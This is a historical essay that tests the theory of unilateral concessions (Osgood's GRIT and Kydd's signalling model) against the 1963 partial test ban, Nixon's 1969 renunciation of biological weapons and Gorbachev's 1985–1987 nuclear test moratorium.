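In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for reciprocation among real governments, those of the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used events data, which list what governments did to one another and score how cooperative or hostile each act was. The book draws on three such data sets and covers 1948 to 1987.

Their statistical method, vector autoregression, predicts how one country treats another from what all three countries did before. Soviet policy shows inertia if Soviet conduct towards the United States depends only on earlier Soviet conduct, and reciprocity if it also depends on how the United States has recently treated the Soviet Union. Goldstein and Freeman found reciprocity, and argued that a strategy of cooperative initiatives and reciprocal responses could draw cooperation from a rival. In a later article,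 *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), they criticized earlier studies for measurement errors and for mostly leaving China out.

However, an average over forty years is weak evidence about any one concession. Events data record what a government did but not why, so a Soviet act that followed an American one may have had other causes. The data also don't distinguish friendly acts that required a large sacrifice from those that an aggressive state could have taken as easily as a peaceful one.

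GRIT also needs a rival that would welcome an agreement. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Evangelista tested GRIT and tit-for-tat against the disarmament talks of 1955. Soviet negotiators moved towards the Western terms that spring, and by May the two sides were close to agreement on the main points of a treaty, but the talks failed. Evangelista concluded from declassified American documents that the United States did not want an agreement then. If so, better-designed concessions would probably not have helped.

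### The road to the American University speech

Eight years later the United States made the first public move, when it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* (Bernstein, 2012) puts the American stockpile in October 1962 at about 27,000 weapons and the Soviet stockpile at about 3,000. The United States also had many more long-range missiles.

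The two countries had already tried to stop testing without a treaty. The Soviet Union announced a unilateral halt in March 1958, which put Washington under heavy political pressure (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). In August President Eisenhower offered to stop for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries held last-minute tests before the moratorium began. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ended it on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over West Berlin, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

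Negotiators spent these years arguing about inspections, which the Americans wanted because an underground test is hard to tell from an earthquake. By the end of 1962 Khrushchev would accept two or three inspections a year. The United States asked for eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev hated the idea of foreign inspectors. Burr and Montford quote his later explanation that the inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

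The missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more eager to reach an agreement. Khrushchev soon wrote to Kennedy that it was time to end nuclear tests "once and for all" (quoted in American University's *JFK's AU Speech*, 2013). In April 1963 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed sending senior representatives to Moscow. The State Department asked the American ambassador to deliver their joint letter in person (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*). On 30 April Khrushchev agreed to receive a personal envoy from Kennedy and suggested a visit on 10–12 June, according to the notes to *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*.

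In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow. To show good faith, he said that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech also records his promise that the United States would not be the first to resume.

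Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere since the end of 1962, so Kennedy was promising not to start again. He needed no agreement to make the promise, but it would lapse if another country tested in the atmosphere. The United States continued to test underground.

The promise also required little sacrifice for at least a year. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a top-secret 1963 paper from the files of General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gives part of the reason. American officials believed that the Soviet Union was about to begin a new series of atmospheric tests, and the United States would not be ready to test in the atmosphere until the summer of 1964. By Kydd's standard the promise was a weak signal, because an aggressive American government would gladly have made it too. Such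 a government would have given up nothing it could have done that year, and the promise might have discouraged the Soviet tests.

The Soviet government had no view of this reasoning, but it could see that the United States had stopped only one kind of testing and had kept all its weapons. The State Department's *June 1963* list of documents shows that American preparations for overseas atmospheric tests were still on the agenda of a meeting on 18 June.

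### The Soviet responses

The Soviet government newspaper Izvestia, which had a reported circulation of more than 4.5 million, published the speech even though parts of it criticized Soviet policy. A report from the time on the website Realtime 1960s describes Muscovites reading it eagerly and quotes a young woman worker telling a friend that it was "all about peace".

The Clinton St. Quarterly dates Khrushchev's order to stop producing strategic bombers to 15 June, five days after the speech. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the "hot line", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. The bomber order was less of a concession than it looked, because the Soviet Union was already relying more on missiles and could resume bomber production. The magazine notes that neither side gave up anything that would close off its future choices.

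Khrushchev's change of position on the test ban mattered more. Until late spring he had rejected a treaty banning all tests except those underground, although the United States had suggested one in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Around 14 June he told the Belgian statesman Paul-Henri Spaak that a partial ban might be possible. In a speech in East Berlin on 2 July, he offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. He blamed the West for the failure to reach a full ban and said the Soviet Union had made this offer before.

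American officials were meanwhile unsure whether Khrushchev was matching the halt. On 14 June they instructed their ambassador in Paris to warn the French of "disturbing indications" that a Soviet test series was about to begin, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the cable. On 21 June Kennedy wrote to Macmillan about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. He thought it increasingly likely that Khrushchev had ordered small atmospheric tests. His advisers had suggested either tacitly accepting such tests as a counterpart to American underground ones, or offering to pause underground tests if Khrushchev put his off. Kennedy was undecided, and worried about looking foolish if he sent negotiators to Moscow without saying anything about the suspected tests.

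Official Russian lists published in the 1990s show no Soviet nuclear tests in 1963, so the American government had for several weeks wrongly suspected the Soviet Union of breaking its restraint. Small explosions are hard to identify from a distance, and Kennedy nearly accused Khrushchev in public on an unconfirmed suspicion.

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would allow none. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, then agreed to a test ban in the three environments where inspections were unnecessary. The negotiators initialed the treaty on 25 July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August. The Senate approved it on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

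### Etzioni's reading and its rivals

Etzioni saw the summer of 1963 as evidence that psychological gestures could start a cycle of concessions. Before 1963 he had argued for a similar plan, which he called gradualism. It began with limited unilateral gestures that required nothing in return. On his account, the Soviet government reciprocated the American steps and then began to offer its own, so Washington had to respond or spoil the new mood.

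The day after the initialing, Khrushchev told Harriman that the speech was the "best statement made by any President since Roosevelt" and that Kennedy should make its positions even stronger. He may have praised it partly to encourage more concessions. But the timing suggests that the speech influenced him, because he had refused a partial ban for years and began to move towards one within days of it.

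It is unclear whether Kennedy was trying out Osgood's plan. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, but one copy came from a man in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Kennedy may never have seen either. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said many years later that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Kennedy did follow some of Osgood's rules. He announced the halt publicly, explained it as part of a wider policy, and kept the American deterrent. But he planned no series of steps, and he made the halt depend on other countries' conduct.

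The treaty also has other explanations. According to the memorandum in Taylor's files, the decision to negotiate came out of private exchanges among Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan before the speech. Kennedy could announce the talks on 10 June because the three leaders had already agreed to hold them. The inspection dispute had made a full ban unattainable, which left a partial ban as the obvious alternative.

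Khrushchev had his own reasons for wanting a treaty. Harriman cabled from Moscow on 18 July that Khrushchev's main concern was his quarrel with the Chinese communists. China was building its own bomb and would refuse to sign, and Khrushchev hoped that a treaty with as many signatories as possible would isolate it. A CIA study of Khrushchev's policy interpreted his turn to limited disarmament as another attempt to improve a weak position, after displays of military strength and the deployment of missiles to Cuba had failed.

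The evidence supports a more modest claim than Etzioni's. The missile crisis gave both leaders a reason to want an agreement, and private letters led them to negotiate. The speech probably made it easier for Khrushchev to accept a partial ban and to present it to his own side as a response to a reasonable adversary. The halt gave him little evidence about American intentions. The treaty also suited the United States, which could keep testing underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered this testing essential to American superiority. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped both countries develop new weapons by making underground tests routine.

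Later writers have applied GRIT to other cases, including Alan Collins to Mikhail Gorbachev's policies and Bidgood to George H.W. Bush's 1991 measures.

### How the exchange of concessions ended

Khrushchev wanted to go further than Kennedy. During the talks he suggested freezing military budgets at their 1963 level and agreeing on the size of the forces stationed in East and West Germany. Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev Sees Possible End to Cold War* reports that on 26 July he said the treaty did not mean an end to the arms race and called for a nonaggression pact between the two alliances. Harriman and Hailsham gave the pact only nominal support, and Khrushchev did not press them on it.

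Etzioni thought the exchange of concessions stalled that autumn, and he gave three reasons for American reluctance. Officials feared that Western hopes for further agreements were running too high. Allies, especially West Germany, objected more and more strongly. And the year before a presidential election was a bad time for further accommodation. If he is right, GRIT stopped partly because it was working, since each Soviet initiative put pressure on the United States to make a concession it had not planned.

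The Soviets were also becoming less responsive. In September Kennedy suggested a joint flight to the moon. Khrushchev turned the idea aside, remarking that "it is good enough on earth", according to a 26 October report in Realtime 1960s' *Khrushchev No Plans to Put Soviet Astronaut on Moon*.

The treaty may have left the Soviet government with a grievance. To win the Joint Chiefs' support, Kennedy accepted conditions that included continued underground testing. But the Taylor memorandum refers to records suggesting that an American diplomat, Llewellyn Thompson, might have told the Soviet ambassador of a tacit understanding that the United States would hold back from underground tests unless the Soviet Union overdid its own. The records disagreed on whether Thompson had said this or only that he could. If he had, according to the memorandum, Moscow must have seen the conditions as a "low blow",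 which could explain any reluctance to take the next step.

Even so, the two governments took several steps after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 that Etzioni missed, according to Bunn. In December the Soviet finance minister announced a cut of 600 million roubles in military spending, about 4 percent, which lowered the armed forces' share of the budget from 16.1 to 14.6 percent, according to *Soviet Budget*, a newspaper report from the time on Papers Past. The cut may have had little to do with the United States. Heffernan's *Farm Shortages May Affect Arms Plan* reported the same month that experts in Washington expected poor harvests to force the Soviet government to move resources from weapons to food.

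On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev each announced a reduction in the production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. These were no longer unilateral initiatives in Osgood's sense, because on 9 March Johnson had proposed a joint announcement. A State Department note describes his advisers' concern when Khrushchev was slow to reply. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev welcomed the cutbacks as a "mutual example", along with the reductions in military budgets. He also told Johnson that "this is not a disarmament measure".

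## The American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969

Kennedy's test halt in 1963 left every American weapon in place. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up all biological weapons and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in April 1972. By then its leaders had secretly approved an expansion of their own programme, which became the largest any country has run.

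### What the United States gave up

Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States was renouncing "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (Nixon, 1969, *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*). He asked the Defense Department to recommend how to dispose of the stocks and confined future work to defence, such as immunization. He also backed a British draft treaty and hoped that other countries would do the same. He kept chemical weapons, promising only that the United States would not use them first. The formal order of the same day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (Office of the Historian, 1969), ended official use of the joint term "chemical and biological warfare" and renamed the biological half the Biological Research Program.

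By then, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, the Army had loaded seven agents into bomblets, spray tanks and other munitions, which it kept in refrigerated bunkers and vans at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas. Five were living organisms, including the bacteria that cause anthrax. The other two were toxins, which are nonliving poisons that organisms produce. Nixon's announcement had not covered toxins, and he added them in February 1970.

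The Army destroyed its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 while American and foreign journalists watched, according to Leitenberg's testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The government began turning over its main research centre, Fort Detrick in Maryland, to cancer research. Bidgood and Revill, in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (2026), add that the government published more about its chemical and biological research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit. They found no sign that it had warned Moscow of the decision in advance.

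### Why, and at what cost

The decision followed a review of chemical and biological policy, which the *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969) describes as the first in over fifteen years. The President's Science Advisory Committee concluded that biological weapons acted slowly, were hard to store and were unpredictable in the field. On 18 November the National Security Council rated their value for retaliation as "not great". It kept chemical weapons partly because it thought that they, unlike biological weapons, were a deterrent.

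Nixon's advisers also wanted to keep biological weapons from spreading. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries would face few obstacles in acquiring some chemical or biological capability. Matthew Meselson, a biologist who advised the government, said in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that it was a "myth" that the advisers had thought the weapons ineffective. They had told Nixon that germs could destroy whole countries. The United States could already do that with nuclear weapons, so if it perfected germ weapons it would only be pioneering them for others.

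There was political pressure too. The American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had caused protests at home and abroad, and 5,000 scientists had signed a petition asking for a review. Bidgood and Revill add that Nixon wanted to look like a peacemaker, though he was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed.

The sacrifice was real but small. After 25 years, the Army had only just produced biological weapons that it thought would succeed in a large attack. But the United States kept its nuclear and chemical weapons, so an aggressive American government could have given up biological weapons almost as easily as a restrained one. By Kydd's standard, the step revealed little about American intentions. A later president could also have reversed it, since scientists who study defences against a disease keep up their skill in handling the organism that causes it.

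The United States gave up little by renouncing germ weapons. If the decision suited the Americans anyway, Moscow had more reason to believe that they had carried it out. Soviet officials could believe that the laboratories had closed without trusting the American government, but many seem not to have believed that the laboratories had closed.

### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. The Soviet Union insisted on a single treaty for both. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that the Soviet position might shift, and by the end of March 1971 Moscow had submitted a draft on biological weapons alone. On 5 August the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force in March 1975.

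Bidgood and Revill think that Nixon's decision helped build momentum for the convention, though nothing in November 1969 pointed to a treaty. Both governments also cared much more about SALT, their talks on limiting nuclear missiles, and seem to have used the convention, which was easier to agree on, as a step towards a SALT agreement. The timing is consistent with either explanation.

American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. The convention banned making and keeping biological weapons but gave nobody the right to look for them. Signing was therefore little evidence that a government able to hide a laboratory would comply.

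### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but the programme had stalled by the late 1960s. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) writes that this was probably because senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made biological ones unnecessary, and because Soviet biology had not recovered from the decades in which the state suppressed genetics. One scientist from the programme recalled that the military command had considered ending it. Zilinskas thinks that Nixon's decision might have strengthened the officers who wanted to end the programme, because the Americans had just decided that such weapons had little military use.

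Those officers lost the argument. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, about four months before the Soviet Union signed the convention. Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971. The new programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and at least seven or eight plants were ready to begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. When the Soviet government ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

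Some of the reasons for the expansion had nothing to do with American restraint. Zilinskas gives a leading role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov feared that Soviet biology was falling further behind the West and, in Zilinskas's view, saw weapons as the quickest way to get money for it. Former colleagues credited him with saying that the Party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The remark may be apocryphal. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the biological programme since the 1950s and needed a new justification for it.

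China was another reason, since an American promise could not make the Soviet border with China any safer. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought there in 1969, and many of the weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought that China was the target. The Soviet delivery systems that the two researchers were able to confirm could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

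### What Soviet officials believed

Russia still keeps the papers on the decision closed, so the evidence about Soviet beliefs comes from interviews, memoirs and a few later documents. This evidence varies with the rank of the person concerned.

Scientists from the secret laboratories told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that they all had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said the United States was cheating. In slides published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg notes that the KGB never presented any evidence. Some scientists found the briefings crude, but others were persuaded, including Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992. "We were the victims of our own gullibility," he wrote in a memoir quoted in The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul*. He came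 to think that the most senior officials must have known the truth.

Zilinskas agrees that the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, the military intelligence service, would have seen from raw reports that the American programme had ended. He also suggests that Smirnov told the General Staff that the Americans had merely moved the work into companies and universities. Both claims are inferences. There is better evidence for the habits that would have made such a story persuasive. The GRU often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals win money for their projects, and former Soviet planners recalled that the Politburo left judgments about threats to the military.

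Soviet officials had one good opportunity to look for themselves. In August 1972 the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, and three colleagues toured former weapons buildings that were to become cancer laboratories. Petrovsky later complained of the visit's "superficiality". Bidgood and Revill describe the site as converted, but Nicholas Wade, who covered the visit for the journal Science, reported that the conversion had hardly begun and that the building looked much as the Army had left it. Even a thorough tour would have come too late to affect the Soviet decision, which the leadership had made months earlier.

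Sergei Rogov, the director of a Moscow institute that studies the United States, later told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. This is one man's recollection, but the suspicion lasted. In a 1990 memorandum to Gorbachev on the Soviet programme, Lev Zaikov, the Party secretary for the defence industry, claimed that the United States had one too. Some Russian scholars still contend that American research on biological weapons continued after 1969.

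### The American deception

From 1965, according to Leitenberg, the FBI and the Army gave Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research to mislead Soviet scientists. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer secretly working for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the agencies added a claim to these messages that the United States was keeping a covert offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. *Polyakov's Run* (2000), an article by the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff, drew attention to the story.

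It is unclear whether anyone tried to correct the story. *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), on the historical blog Restricted Data, points out that a correction might not have worked, because Soviet intelligence would have had little reason to believe an admission that earlier messages were false.

The harm done by the deception is disputed, and even Leitenberg's own accounts differ. In their 2012 history, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, he and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed. In 2014 he told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision. None of his informants had heard of the messages, and the Central Committee papers he had obtained do not mention them. Soviet intelligence also never found the supposed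 programme.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Central Committee papers date from 1986 to 1992, some fifteen years after the decision, and the weapons scientists were too junior at the time to know the reasons for it. The false messages also reached Moscow while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were pressing their case. The messages may have helped, but nobody has shown that the people who made the decision saw them.

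Soviet leaders had reason to worry about American germ weapons even without the messages. Garthoff found an archive reference to a top-secret decree of 17 August 1967, though he could not obtain the decree. In it, the leaders reviewed evidence of a large and successful American programme and called for Soviet preparations to match it. The belief that the United States had such a programme was correct in 1967, and Soviet officials who held it would have needed strong evidence to give it up two years later.

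### Restraint that cannot be seen

Unlike the players in Kydd's game, neither government in 1972 could be sure what the other had done. Soviet officials could learn that the Army had destroyed its stocks, but they could not tell from this whether weapons work had moved elsewhere.

Suppose a Soviet analyst thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the Americans had really stopped. A government moving its programme into secret laboratories might well destroy its old stocks as cover, say four times out of five. Seeing the stocks destroyed should then raise the analyst's estimate only to about 12 percent, so the analyst could reasonably remain unconvinced.

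This was largely a result of the technology. A fermenter that makes vaccine can also grow anthrax, and the same laboratory can study how to stop a disease and how to spread it. Soviet offensive and defensive teams often worked in the same institutes, and Biopreparat did some real civilian work, about 15 percent of the total by Leitenberg's figure, as a cover for the rest. Officials who hid weapons research in civilian laboratories would easily suspect the Americans of doing the same.

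The United States also knew little about the Soviet programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judged American intelligence on it in the 1970s to be "meager and often of dubious value". In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, and the Soviet government covered up the cause. American officials protested several times under Carter and Reagan, but the convention gave them no way to send inspectors. The West got its first detailed inside account in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

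Inspections came later and were only partly successful. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme, and that September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit its military biological sites. Visits to other facilities between 1992 and 1994 confirmed Western suspicions. But the agreement was reciprocal, and Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas and insisted on settling definitions before they would open the military sites. The talks ended in 1996. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, Russia's three main military biological laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

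## Gorbachev's nuclear test moratorium, 1985–1987

In August 1985 the Soviet Union declared a moratorium on nuclear testing that lasted 19 months. The United States carried out more than 20 nuclear tests in that time. American officials did not dispute that the Soviet tests had stopped, but they doubted that stopping showed any goodwill. Soviet officials, by contrast, had doubted that the United States really gave up its biological weapons.

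### Nineteen months

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, a day before new arms talks opened in Geneva. The talks made little progress. On 10 June he wrote to President Reagan proposing that all the nuclear powers stop nuclear explosions "as soon as possible". The proposal took up a few lines of a long letter that dwelt on the dangers of SDI, the American missile-defence programme. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan* describes the letter as containing, at first glance, nothing particularly new.

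In the same letter, Gorbachev told Reagan that on national security "neither side can or will rely on assurances of good intentions". He was rejecting American assurances about SDI and argued that each side had to judge a weapon by what it could do. By that standard, a test moratorium would offer little reassurance, since it leaves every existing weapon in place.

Gorbachev wrote again on 28 July. The next day he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, until 1 January 1986. The moratorium would continue after that if the United States stopped too, according to Safronchuk's *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative* (1985), which the Soviet mission circulated at the United Nations.

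An American research centre had suggested the August date to Moscow that spring. Its deputy director, a retired admiral, found the Soviet reply "troublesome" because it left open whether the halt depended on American action, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

Gorbachev extended the moratorium even though the United States kept testing. He extended it in January 1986 as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, in May in a speech about the Chernobyl accident, and in August, when he set a new end date of 1 January 1987. In December, Zaykov, Sokolov and colleagues (1986), a group that included the defence minister, proposed announcing that Soviet testing would resume after the first American test of 1987. Gorbachev renewed the moratorium again in January 1987, and it ended when the United States tested in February.

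### Why Washington did not believe it

Khrushchev had abruptly ended his own moratorium in 1961. According to Bidgood and Revill, Jack Matlock, who handled Soviet affairs on Reagan's National Security Council staff, recalled that many in the administration were determined "never to be taken in again". That experience was a good reason not to join a moratorium without inspections, but a weaker reason to dismiss one that the Soviet Union was observing alone, because the United States was still testing and so lost nothing.

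American officials also believed that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping. Reagan told reporters in August that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would keep the United States from catching up. An early draft of his reply to Gorbachev that month, in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (4)* (1985), mentions an "apparent acceleration" of Soviet testing. A later draft, in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* (1985), adds that the Soviet Union had completed its "essential testing for 1985". The Heritage Foundation's *The Nuclear Test Resolution* made the same charge in public. Even if the charge was true, it could explain only the five-month halt that Gorbachev had first announced, not the absence of Soviet tests in 1986.

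Some officials thought that Gorbachev's real aim was to stop SDI, and they were probably right in part. A Soviet paper prepared for the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on space-based weapons and on directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Bidgood and Revill caution that the archives hold much less on how the moratorium began. In any case, wanting to stop SDI does not show what type of state the Soviet Union was. An aggressive government would want to block a shield that might protect the United States from Soviet missiles, and so would a restrained one that feared the United States might strike first from behind it.

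Gorbachev's public announcement of the halt increased the suspicion. Because it came a day after the private letter, Reagan's staff took it for showmanship. Matlock later called this "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected". Osgood had recommended public announcements, but in 1985 the publicity made the concession look insincere. Bidgood and Revill conclude that a government that wants to build trust should tell its rival privately before it tells the world. Kennedy had come close to this in 1963, when private letters preceded his speech.

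However, Gorbachev had already raised a joint moratorium privately in the June letter, and Washington had shown little interest. A longer private approach might have worked better, but the case gives no direct evidence for that.

The White House handled its own offer in much the same way. On 18 July, Matlock's *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev* (1985) mentioned that the State Department was preparing to invite Soviet experts to the Nevada test site. When Gorbachev's letter arrived ten days later, officials rushed to publish the invitation as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". The White House statement (Reagan Library, 1985) calls the offer unconditional and a "unilateral step". TASS, the Soviet news agency, dismissed it as a distraction from American reluctance to limit testing.

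### Belief and reciprocation

Reagan's officials often said they could not accept a test ban they could not verify. On 5 December 1985 Gorbachev wrote that if the United States joined the moratorium, American inspectors could come to the Soviet Union to settle questions about cheating. According to Time, the offer was deliberately vague, but the administration, which had dismissed the moratorium as a propaganda ploy, "began listening".

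The United States did not change its policy. In a directive of 23 December 1985, Reagan concluded that the country had to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons to deter aggression. In August 1986 a State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986).

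Unlike the restrained states in Kydd's game, Reagan's government wanted to keep testing whatever it thought of its rival's intentions, because it was building new weapons. It would probably have refused to join the moratorium even if it had believed Gorbachev completely, so its refusal is poor evidence of how much it distrusted him.

### Who has just finished building

Under the American modernization programme, which began in 1981, Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, planned to deploy the new MX missile and put nuclear cruise missiles on submarines. The Soviet programme had begun in the late 1970s and slowed by 1985. Bidgood and Revill cite the nuclear specialist Pavel Podvig's finding that the Soviet Union started only one new strategic programme in the 1980s, a version of its SS-18 missile. Reagan said at the time that the Soviet Union was "ahead of us" in developing and modernizing its weapons,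 according to Papers Past's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985). Nicholas Wheeler, who has studied trust between rival leaders, writes that the administration saw the moratorium as a "cynical attempt to blunt US nuclear plans".

Suppose that each side needs ten tests to complete a generation of weapons, and that the Soviet Union has carried out nine and the United States three. A mutual halt would prevent one Soviet test and seven American ones. An aggressive Soviet government would gladly propose this to preserve its advantage, so the proposal would give no information about Soviet intentions.

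A halt that only the Soviet Union observes instead erases the Soviet advantage, because the United States carries out its remaining seven tests. If the halt lasts long enough, the Soviet Union also falls behind on the next generation of weapons. An aggressive government might accept a few months of this in the hope of embarrassing its rival into stopping its own tests, but would have less and less reason to continue once the rival had clearly refused.

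The length of the halt was better evidence of Soviet restraint than the announcement, because even an aggressive government might pause after finishing a test series. To use invented figures, an American analyst might have put the chance that the Soviet government was restrained at 20 percent. If a restrained government had a 90 percent chance of stopping for five months after a finished series, and an aggressive one an 80 percent chance, the first five months should have raised the analyst's estimate only to about 22 percent. If the chances of stopping for the full 19 months were 60 percent and 20 percent, the whole halt should have raised it to about 43 percent. A sceptic would choose other figures, but anyone who explained the halt by the finished test series should have seen it as stronger evidence of restraint in 1987 than in 1985.

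A government can check whether its rival stopped testing at a convenient moment. It can look for a rush of tests just before the halt by comparing their number with the number in the same months of earlier years. It can also work out when the rival will next need to test, based on the missiles and bombers it is developing, and see whether the halt lasts beyond that date. Or it can propose different terms, such as a mutual halt that starts a year later or after each side has carried out the same number of further tests. A rival that only wants to preserve its advantage would lose interest in those terms. Reagan did not make such an offer. He invited Soviet experts to Nevada, which was useful for measuring tests but could not show whether Gorbachev would accept a halt that restricted both sides equally.

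In August 1986, the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts reported that Gorbachev had publicly acknowledged "justified" alarm in letters about the moratorium (FBIS 1986). Its analysts thought he was trying to reassure the Soviet public and the military that arms control would not endanger the country. This suggests that the moratorium was causing him political trouble at home, though a leader trying to impress foreigners might also publicize such complaints.

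In a letter of 12 September 1985, also among the Reagan Library's papers, Gorbachev agreed that tests were important for keeping weapons effective and developing new ones, and said that this was why he wanted to end them. He argued that both countries already had so many weapons that neither would be less secure without tests. That was a fair answer to the fear of attack, but it did not address the complaint that the two sides were at different stages of their programmes. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to begin unilateral measures when they and their rivals are at similar stages of modernization.

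### What persistence achieved

In *GRIT, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War* (1998), the political scientist Alan Collins examined Gorbachev's policy as a case of GRIT, Osgood's strategy of announced concessions. He argued that Soviet willingness to continue the moratorium "in the face of US resistance" began to break down Western distrust. Goldstein and Freeman had reached a similar but narrower conclusion in 1990, finding that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image among the American public, US allies and "a few" Reagan administration officials.

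Most of the people the moratorium persuaded did not make American nuclear policy. The survey experiments on the Iran agreement found a similar pattern. An improved image abroad may still have mattered, since allied governments and Congress could press the White House to negotiate.

As in Osgood's plan, Gorbachev announced the moratorium, asked for a response and persisted without one. But he gave it end dates, which made each renewal look like a deadline for the United States. There is also little sign that he was following a theory. Collins himself called Gorbachev's use of the strategy "perhaps unconscious" in his *Reply* (1999) to a critic.

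Collins also described a difficulty that Kydd's model leaves out. The Reagan administration seemed intent on "pocketing" Soviet concessions and believed that its own toughness had produced them. Kydd's players see a cooperative act as a sign of either good intentions or a trick, but American officials could also see it as a sign of weakness. A government that sees weakness may believe its rival is sincere and still conclude that it should keep up the pressure.

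Jason Ralph accepted in *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) that GRIT played a role in ending the military conflict, but objected that the Cold War was about more than weapons. By Collins's account, Ralph thought American officials doubted Gorbachev's ability to carry out his aims more than the aims themselves, and would not fully reciprocate until his position was secure. A halt in testing could do little to remove that doubt, because a successor could resume it. Collins replied that nobody had shown how influential the officials who held this view were.

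The clearest results came in the narrower field of nuclear testing, though none of them stopped the tests. American and Soviet experts met six times in Geneva between July 1986 and July 1987. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to start full negotiations. Each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, and later that year they carried out the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's site. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons.

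The talks followed an American plan more closely than a Soviet one. Reagan had proposed exchange visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev took office. In August 1985 American officials drafted a letter from Shultz to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, which proposed visits, then ratification of the two treaties, then talks on a lower limit. The draft refers to initiatives "by both our countries" and suggests using the "momentum" they had created. The moratorium probably helped make testing an urgent subject, and the United States then steered the talks towards measuring explosions instead of ending tests.

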